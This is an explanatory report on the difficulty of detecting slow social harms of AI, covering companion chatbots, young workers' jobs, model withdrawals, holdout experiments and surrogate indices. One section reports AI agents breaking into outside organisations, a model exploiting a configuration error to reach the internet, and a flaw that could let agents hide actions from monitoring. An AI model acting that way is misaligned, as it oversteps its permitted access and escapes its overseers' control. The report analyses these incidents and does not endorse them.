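The trial's results can also be read in different ways. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues report that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. In a different abstract for the study, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Adjusting for time spent is risky because the voices made people talk for longer. Participants also averaged just over five minutes a day, so we can learn very little from the trial about people who spend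 their evenings with a companion chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of a language model to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people talked to one only once.

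Participants at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after twenty sessions the difference was 4 points. Yet their sadness at the thought of conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

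If this pattern holds outside the trial, user ratings are a poor guide to a companion's long-term effects. A developer who tests a warmer chatbot for a day will see that people like it, but not that by the end of the month they like it less and find it harder to leave. But attachment doesn't always grow. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier three-week study in which people became less drawn to a chatbot and confided in it less.

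The longer studies are surveys rather than randomised trials. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four countries up to four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a significant change in connection. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

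*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so a year later, and people who were heavily engaged at that point had lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that link. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't be sure which came first. The effects of early use through later use were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

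Keeping people in such a study is hard. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 a year later. At that rate, about eight would remain after five years. Losses usually slow over time, but the people who leave may be those doing worst, or those who lost interest in chatbots and are doing fine.

Some people may benefit. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that among 291 older adults living alone, frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. The same product could help an elderly widow with few visitors and harm a teenager who stops seeing her friends.

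Four weeks or even twelve months is too short to detect a harm that takes five years to appear. Much of what people fear from emotional reliance on AI, such as never learning to handle an argument with a partner, would take that long.

### First jobs

Employment has the longest useful record, because payroll companies were already collecting data on it before ChatGPT was released. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used data from ADP, a large American payroll firm. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. It found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

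The August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found a gap of 19 per cent for young workers. Someone who looked only at total employment would see little harm, even though a new graduate in an exposed field could be having a very hard time.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Most jobs that AI can do are done at a computer, and many of those moved out of the office in 2020. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers got more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for junior staff. If training beginners over video calls is harder, firms may have hired fewer of them regardless of AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit technology firms around the same time.

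The Stanford economists had checked for this in 2025. They found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, and also in jobs that people can't easily do from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the full explanation. It could still be part of it, since exposed jobs that have to be done in person differ from programming in many other ways, and firms may have taken a few years to notice that remote beginners were learning slowly.

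*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours about two years after ChatGPT's release. This contradicts the earlier evidence less than it seems to, because people already in work may be doing fine while firms stop recruiting.

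Supporters of gradual deployment can read the American figures as an early warning, which governments received within three years and can act on with training or hiring subsidies. Critics can argue that the harm was already under way while economists were still debating its cause. A shortage of experienced staff would take longer to appear. If firms hire too few 23-year-old programmers in 2026, they may not miss them until about 2036, when they need people to lead projects. Payroll records will show the shortage if it happens, but people may not be able to tell whether AI or remote work caused it.

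### What the existing follow-up can show

The longest follow-up for each effect is still short of five years.

| Possible harm | Longest follow-up | Main weakness | Could it show a five-year effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' unassisted detection | 3 years (Okumura and colleagues) | Doctors also gain experience | No |
| Judgment in radiation planning | 1 year (Ehsan and colleagues) | Self-report, no group without AI | No |
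| Students' learning | 45 days (Barcaui); eleven quarters of platform data | One subject in the longer data | Only its beginning |
| Independent judgment | A few weeks | Very few studies | No |
| Emotional reliance | 4 weeks in trials (Kirk and colleagues); 12 months in surveys (Zhang and colleagues) | Heavy dropout in the surveys | No |
| Young people's employment | Over 3 years (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Other changes in the same jobs | Not yet, but the records continue |
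| Growing up with chatbots | Nothing long enough | The technology is too new | No |
| Skill of people trained with AI from the start | Nothing long enough | No earlier skill to compare with | No |

The last two rows have no usable long-term evidence. There is also none for lasting changes in emotional life or independent judgment, because the existing studies are too short. Researchers know that losses in working skills and learning can happen, but they have little idea whether these losses grow, level off or disappear.

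### Easier to record and harder to isolate

AI's defenders have good reasons to expect earlier warnings than people had with lead. Chat logs preserve a record of exposure from years before, as did the baby teeth that Needleman collected. They can be a better record, because they show what a person was exposed to as well as how much. Li and colleagues note that users tell an assistant directly what worries them, whereas a social media feed is based on what they click on.

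Researchers can also do experiments with AI that they could never have done with lead. Kirk and colleagues gave people versions of an AI set to precise levels of warmth, from cold to cloying, and found that the moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. AI speeds up the research too. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort participants' descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues used one to rate how warmly 100 other models behaved. If researchers trace a harm to a model's behaviour, its developer can change that model for everyone within days.

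But Needleman also needed IQ tests and a comparison group with little lead, and a chat log provides neither. It can show that a student asked for 400 essays, but not whether she can write one herself. The log is also private, so outsiders need the company's permission to study it, as with Facebook.

A language model can analyse 10,000 interviews in an afternoon, but a study of what happens after five years of use still takes five years. Changing a model centrally stops further exposure but doesn't undo the harm that remains. For example, a software update won't restore a dosimetrist's ability to plan radiation treatments by hand if she has forgotten how.

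Central updates also make long studies harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became friendlier by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Researchers who began a five-year study in 2023 would have measured a less friendly product at the start than at the end. Lead did not change between 1925 and 1975, so findings from one decade were still informative about the next.

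Many of AI's effects also arrive together. A pupil may get an AI tutor, an AI companion and easier homework in the same year, while her parents worry about their jobs. Low marks, loneliness and unemployment all have dozens of ordinary causes, unlike the birth defects from thalidomide, so most of AI's suspected slow harms are closer to the cases of lead and Facebook.

The biggest problem may be that so few people remain unexposed to AI. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had already used it for company or emotional support in the past year. Suppose researchers compare a school where every pupil uses AI with one that forbids it, but three-quarters of the pupils at the second school use it at home. The difference between the schools will be only a quarter of AI's real effect, and the researchers will need 16 times as many pupils to detect it.

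Comparing heavy users with light users avoids this problem, but brings back the question of why some people use AI so much more than others. Researchers could also compare countries with different levels of access to AI, but those countries also differ in schools, incomes and much else. Researchers who recruit eight-year-olds in 2026 could have five-year results in 2031, but they would need to recruit enough children who will still be using very little AI by then.

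## How quickly AI use becomes hard to reverse

By the time a five-year study of children and chatbots is finished, AI may be too entrenched for anyone to act on the results. Some kinds of entrenchment happen much faster than others. People can get attached to a chatbot within weeks, while a profession may take decades to lose everyone who learned to work without one. It also matters what someone wants to reverse, since replacing one model with another is much easier than getting people to give up chatbots.

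### Habit and attachment

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, whose flattery it had corrected that April, for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

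Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user said that losing their creative partner without notice was a huge blow to their business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public may not be typical, so the posts can't show how common such attachment or dependence was among ChatGPT's users.

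On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced its second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, set for 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model after the first attempt because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It added that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Other companies' software could still use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

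The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people missed GPT-4o, because users on the free plan could no longer choose it. Even 0.1 per cent of a service with hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people. But the protests delayed the withdrawal by only six months, which suggests that a determined company can overcome users' attachment to a particular model.

Attachment to chatbots in general may be much harder to overcome. OpenAI says the complaints shaped GPT-4o's successors, which got better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes made switching easier, but if the warmth itself makes people rely too much on a chatbot, the newer models could continue the harm.

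Withdrawing a model can also hurt the people the withdrawal is meant to protect. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, and grief over discontinued AI companions was a growing concern in them. In a check, about three in ten flagged posts were false positives, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general public. Still, the finding fits earlier research that Lai cites, in which users of the companion apps Replika and Soulmate described changes or shutdowns as a death.

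*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Even if no AI system plans this, companies will be most reluctant to remove the models that users would miss most. Some users also see withdrawal as a question of rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts, nearly a tenth of which were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

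### Lost skills and closed training routes

The dosimetrists who got slower at planning radiation treatments by hand could probably recover with practice. Replacing people who never learned to work without AI is much harder. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, people retire at a steady rate, and everyone who joins after AI arrives trains with it. After ten years, a quarter of the profession will never have worked without AI, and after twenty years, half. Some of the others will have lost their skills by then, so the profession could run short of teachers well before the last of the older generation retires.

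Employers can close a training route without meaning to. If AI handles the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on, a firm saves money by hiring fewer beginners. The fall in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI may be an early sign of this. A firm could start hiring beginners again within months, but they would need years to become experienced.

### Dependent firms and sunk investment

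AI developers may be the firms that depend most on AI. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic stopped using Claude in its research, its models would improve roughly half as fast while its rivals carried on.

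Ordinary firms have less reason to fear a sudden collapse, but they can still become dependent on AI by dismissing staff, rewriting procedures or moving records into a supplier's system. Some may take these steps too early. The Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected show growing concern about workplaces adopting AI too soon.

Sunk investment also keeps a technology in use, because once it is built, its owners weigh its income only against the cost of running it. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and lasts five years. If it earns $2 billion a year, it brings in $10 billion and costs $15 billion in total, so nobody who foresaw this would build it. But once it exists, the owner is $1 billion a year better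 off running it than switching it off. News of a harm that would have prevented the investment may therefore not be enough to end the technology's use once the money has been spent.

Investors also come to have something to lose. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Funds that track global share indexes then had to buy the stock, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Many people with pensions may now own a little of Anthropic without choosing to, and a law that hurt its business would cost them money.

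### Political influence

AI companies and their investors can also spend directly on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Developers sometimes use their influence to support regulation. On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal law that states could strengthen. His proposals include mandatory testing and a regulator able to block dangerous models. But according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the tests would concentrate on biological and cyber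 threats, loss of control and national security. They would be unlikely to detect a gradual decline in pupils' reasoning, so a company could sincerely support such a law and still resist action on slow harms.

Governments are adopting AI themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and also points to $800 million in American military contracts with four AI companies. Officials who rely on a product at work may be slower to restrict it, though they may also understand its faults better.

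### Model weights that nobody can recall

On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI published the weights of two other models under the name gpt-oss. It could remove GPT-4o because the model ran on computers it controlled, but it can't recall gpt-oss, just as Meta couldn't recall the leaked Llama weights. If recalling such a model is the only way to remedy a harm, the time to entrenchment is roughly the time until somebody downloads the weights, which may be minutes.

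Published weights cannot be recalled, but this matters less for slow harms, because most people use whatever is new and convenient, and an old model has little effect on society if hardly anyone runs it. Publication is most dangerous where a few users can do great damage. It could also matter for AI companions, since a person who loves a particular model could keep using it indefinitely, whatever its developer later learned about its effects.

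### Decades or years

How long society has to correct AI's effects also depends on how fast AI spreads. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that large economic and social effects will take decades. They argue that new AI methods can arrive quickly, but that adoption of the products built with them is slow because organisations have to change. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to have a visible effect on American productivity, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

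Safety concerns also slow adoption in fields where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

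The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about ten years, replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT on a phone immediately. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm, and that little stops an AI company from using its own latest model.

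Those percentages count anyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a fair point about influence, but hours are more useful for judging how hard AI would be to give up, because people who use something for ten minutes a week can usually manage without it.

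### Why users are fast and firms are slow

Consumer figures since 2024 favour the AI Futures Project. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in less than four years.

Figures for firms are harder to interpret. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, about 4 per cent of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10 per cent did two years later. If the share keeps rising by three percentage points a year, it will reach half of all firms in about 13 more years, but if it keeps growing 2.5-fold every two years, it will do so in about three and a half. A harm that takes seven years to trace and remedy would be remedied before half of firms had adopted AI in the first case, but well afterwards in the second.

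The bureau has since broadened its question, which raised the figure to nearly a fifth at the end of 2025, so the newer figures aren't comparable with the older ones. The survey also counts a five-person plumbing firm the same as a supermarket chain. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it.

Investment in AI has moved even faster than consumer use, but it reflects what investors expect rather than what society has adopted. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed for years. If AI investment also runs that far ahead of use, AI will have wealthy defenders before most firms depend on it.

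Consumers can take up AI quickly while firms change slowly, because many people can use it for only a small part of their work. If 40 per cent of workers use AI for 5 per cent of their hours, it is used in 2 per cent of all work hours. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute without asking anyone, but a firm that wants to rely on AI may first need to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and redesign people's jobs.

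The same difference affects how easily they could stop. A firm whose employees use a chatbot to tidy up their emails could ban it at once with little disruption, but a firm that has replaced its customer service department with one could not. Doctors who consult ChatGPT informally are somewhere in between. The hospital has no contract to cancel and may not know who is using it, but it has kept its old procedures, so a doctor who stops can go back to them.

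The evidence of slow adoption gives some reason to think that society will have time to correct harms that depend on firms reorganising. It gives very little reason to expect the same for emotional reliance, which doesn't require reorganisation or any institution's approval. For example, a child can come to depend on a companion chatbot before her school has written a policy on AI.

### What developers stopped in 2026

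Fast adoption would be less worrying if developers could stop quickly, and in 2026 they showed that they sometimes can. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

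OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful actions. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

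On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A week into it, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also paused some of its training environments that summer.

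These decisions suggest that developers can stop despite competition. But sudden incidents or worrying behaviour in tests prompted them, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a slow harm. OpenAI could find out which model had reached the internet, when and how, and then test whether its repairs worked. If a generation of students gradually began to reason less well, nobody would be able to identify when the decline started.

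Even sudden harms sometimes took a while to become public. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

The developers had also stopped at the easiest time. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI depended on GPT-6.1 Astra or on a model still in training, so there was no equivalent of the #keep4o movement, and OpenAI kept working on its customer products throughout the August pause. Correcting a slow harm would mean restricting something people had used for years. When OpenAI tried to restrict GPT-4o, it gave way within days.

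### A delay without an incident

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. It had directed teams of AI agents to try to escape from its closed research environments, and then fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

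Anthropic then delayed a model, though no incident had prompted it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

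This is better evidence that a developer can act before something goes wrong, but outsiders have little way to check it. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky.

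Other critics think the delay is real but much too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the delay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Lifland is writing about superintelligent AI, but the length of the delay is an even bigger problem for slow social harms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer would need more than 40 such delays in a row to see the effects of five years' use of one model before training the next.

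## Ways to shorten the delay or keep withdrawal possible

Hardly anyone expects a developer to wait five years between models. The practical alternatives are to shorten feedback latency by detecting slow harms sooner while a product spreads, or to lengthen the time to entrenchment by making sure people can still give the product up when the evidence arrives.

### Keeping some people unexposed

Facebook created comparison groups by accident when it opened to one college after another. A developer can create them on purpose by releasing a product to different regions in random order, or by keeping a feature from a randomly chosen group of users for several years, which software companies call a long-term holdout.

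Either approach needs a lot of people if the harm is uncommon. Suppose 2.0 per cent of people have some bad outcome without the feature and 2.2 per cent have it with the feature. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. In this case n is about 80,600.

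A start-up with 50,000 users could not run this study, but OpenAI easily could. The two groups together would need only about one in 7,400 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The increase would also be worth finding, since 0.2 per cent of those users is 2.4 million people.

Keeping the comparison group unexposed is harder. Someone who lacks a feature in ChatGPT can get it from a rival. If half the comparison group does so, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 330,000 people in each group. Developers can probably run a holdout for one feature, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, but they can't keep people away from chatbots altogether.

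People in the two groups also affect one another, which researchers call spillover. If half a class does its homework with AI, the teacher may set harder homework for everyone, and pupils without AI may copy from friends who have it. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole schools to each group, but pupils at the same school tend to be alike, so each additional pupil provides less information. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.01 between schoolmates, the study needs about six times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually, or nearly 1,000 schools in each group. Even a study that large would miss an effect that reaches everybody, such as employers across the country hiring fewer beginners.

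Internet companies have some experience with long holdouts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. A typical experiment on these platforms lasts between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have tested single features for longer.

One of Facebook's holdouts shows why running one for years can be worth the trouble. The company showed a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality checks, such as the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had looked only at the first month, it might have concluded that loosening the checks was good for business.

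The experts thought reversals like this were rare, and that they seem more common because they are interesting enough to get published. That is somewhat reassuring for people who favour learning from use. But the platforms measured business outcomes such as visits and revenue, and a user who is getting lonelier may well visit more often. Companies also tend to end tests early when the results are very bad, so they know less about how those effects would have developed.

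A two-year holdout measures the combined effect of every update developers made to the product in that time, so it doesn't show which update to reverse. It also can't make a slow harm appear sooner, though it avoids the years of argument about the cause that would otherwise follow.

### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

Researchers could save more time by measuring early indicators that predict the slow outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several of them. It needs an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome, and older records of other people that include both the early outcomes and the long-term one. Researchers then take four steps:

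1. Choose early outcomes through which the treatment is likely to have its long-term effect.
2. Use the older records to work out how well those early outcomes predict the long-term one.
3. Apply that relationship to each person in the experiment to get a predicted long-term outcome, the surrogate index.
4. Compare the average index of people who got the treatment with that of people who didn't.

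In an invented example, an AI tutor lowers pupils' unaided scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.05 in reading. In older school records, a score one standard deviation higher goes with 6 per cent higher earnings at age 30 for maths and 4 per cent for reading. The predicted effect of the tutor is a loss of

0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 per cent

of earnings, and a school could know this more than a decade before the pupils turned 30.

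The method did well in a test on a Californian job programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues used data from three other places to learn how early results predict later ones, and then predicted an effect of 6.1 points from Riverside's first six quarters. Extrapolating the average effect of those six quarters would have given 11.7 points. But the index needed all six quarters of data, because with only one it predicted 1.1 points.

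The prediction is reliable only under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the people who got the treatment are otherwise similar to those who didn't, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the measured early outcomes, and that nothing unmeasured influences both the early and long-term outcomes. Comparability means that early outcomes predict later ones in the same way in the older records as in the experiment.

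Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from the two sets of data whether these assumptions hold. If surrogacy fails and the long-term outcome has no natural limits, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to relax the requirement that no unmeasured factors are involved, but researchers would still need another assumption in its place.

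Comparability is doubtful for AI because the older records describe people who grew up without it. A good maths score at 14 may predict earnings differently for someone who enters a job market full of AI, so the 6 per cent in the example could be wrong even if the trial was perfect. Surrogacy is also doubtful, since a companion chatbot might affect a girl's adult relationships by keeping her from learning to handle arguments, a skill no school test measures.

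The method can also make mistakes in easier conditions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions at Netflix with results after two months. The two agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because most of the tests had no clear effect either way. Of the changes that Netflix would have adopted based on the index, 21 per cent failed to show a clear benefit at two months. The index also missed 35 per cent of all the changes that did show a clear benefit by then.

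### A heart drug that improved the indicator

An early indicator can improve while the outcome it is meant to predict gets much worse. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope that these drugs would save lives.

American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a different and more serious rhythm problem. By then there were signs that the drug could itself disturb the heart's rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. It took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo.

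Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The researchers had stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also made fatal heart rhythm disturbances more likely. Nobody could detect this effect on survival by counting extra beats, so the count failed as a surrogate for survival. A regulator who had looked only at the count would have judged the treatment a success.

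CAST found the harm quickly because the effect was so large. By the formula for holdouts, about 370 patients per group would have been enough to detect it, compared with 80,600 for the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. If the drugs had raised deaths only slightly, the trial could easily have missed the increase.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later erred in the other direction by applying the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Some of those patients may have gone without a useful drug.

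CAST gives a good reason to treat bad news from an early indicator differently from good news. If pupils' unaided scores fall after a school adopts AI, the school could pause the expansion without knowing what they will earn at 30. If the scores rise, it could expand but keep following the pupils. But a developer who tracks 20 unrelated indicators at the 5 per cent significance level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so it would be better to choose a few indicators in advance and try to replicate any worrying result before acting on it.

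Companies also have to avoid optimizing for the indicator itself. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that finds that users active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people will then be active on day seven, but they may be no more likely to stay. The experts saw no substitute for long experiments and advised running at least a few to check the indicators.

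### Looking in more places

Few outsiders can study what chatbots do to people over time. Such a study has to link AI companies' records of who used a chatbot and how with school, hospital and tax records of what happened to those people.

Belli points out that chatbots are harder to study from outside than social media, where researchers can see what a platform recommends to public accounts. Only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can ask people to donate their chats, but this is slow, and the people who agree may differ from other users.

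The Digital Services Act gives researchers in Europe a right to platform data, but rules written for AI are weaker in this respect. According to Belli, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. A company can choose the test and decide what counts as harmful behaviour.

Belli would prefer something closer to European food law, which defines what is safe and has officials take their own samples. This would help with chatbots that encourage self-harm, since an inspector can find that in a conversation. It would help much less with slow harms, because nobody can tell from a sample of conversations whether a user will be lonelier in five years. To detect slow harms, researchers also need access to the same users' outcomes, ideally in a secure facility where they can link records without seeing names.

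Long-running studies of children could provide some of those outcomes fairly cheaply, because adding questions about chatbots costs far less than starting a new study. The American study that Jason Nagata and colleagues used to examine social media began measuring children years before any of them could have used ChatGPT. But those children were already teenagers when ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show what happens to someone who starts using chatbots at six. A new study of younger children would have to begin soon, while some of them still have little contact with AI.

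Reading people's complaints is a quick way to look for unexpected harms. In an October 2026 study, Rowe and colleagues searched 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model grouped the complaints about AI into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones without starting from an existing list, and researchers checked samples at each stage. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, posts expressing grief appeared in the data within days.

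The method can find harms that experts haven't thought to list. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 risks, which had no equivalent to grief over a lost companion. But their own categories left out three of the experts' risks, including the concentration of power. More than 70 per cent of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and few people can trace a change in society to a product they use.

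Mining posts works much better for quick harms than for slow ones, because a person has to notice that something is wrong and suspect AI before posting about it. A doctor who hasn't noticed her skill fading won't complain, and neither will a teenager who has never known life without a chatbot. Posts can still help with slow harms that some people recognise early, as the oncologist did when he felt his intuition rusting. Researchers could then test whether the same thing is happening to people who haven't complained.

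### Keeping a way back

This evidence is useful only if somebody can act on it. One approach is to let a product expand only when the evidence supports it, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. A regulator might let a companion chatbot go from one million children to ten million once the first group has used it for two years without a decline in friendships. But if the harm takes ten years to appear, the regulator must either keep the product at one million children for ten years or let it expand without knowing whether it causes that harm.

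If a product's approval has an expiry date, the product comes off sale unless the company can justify keeping it, whereas normally it stays on sale until someone proves it harmful. The EU's 2009 pesticide law sets such dates, and first approvals last at most ten years. But regulators can extend an approval when a review runs late. The approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, was due to expire in December 2022, but the safety review wasn't finished, so the EU extended the approval by a year and then renewed it for ten more.

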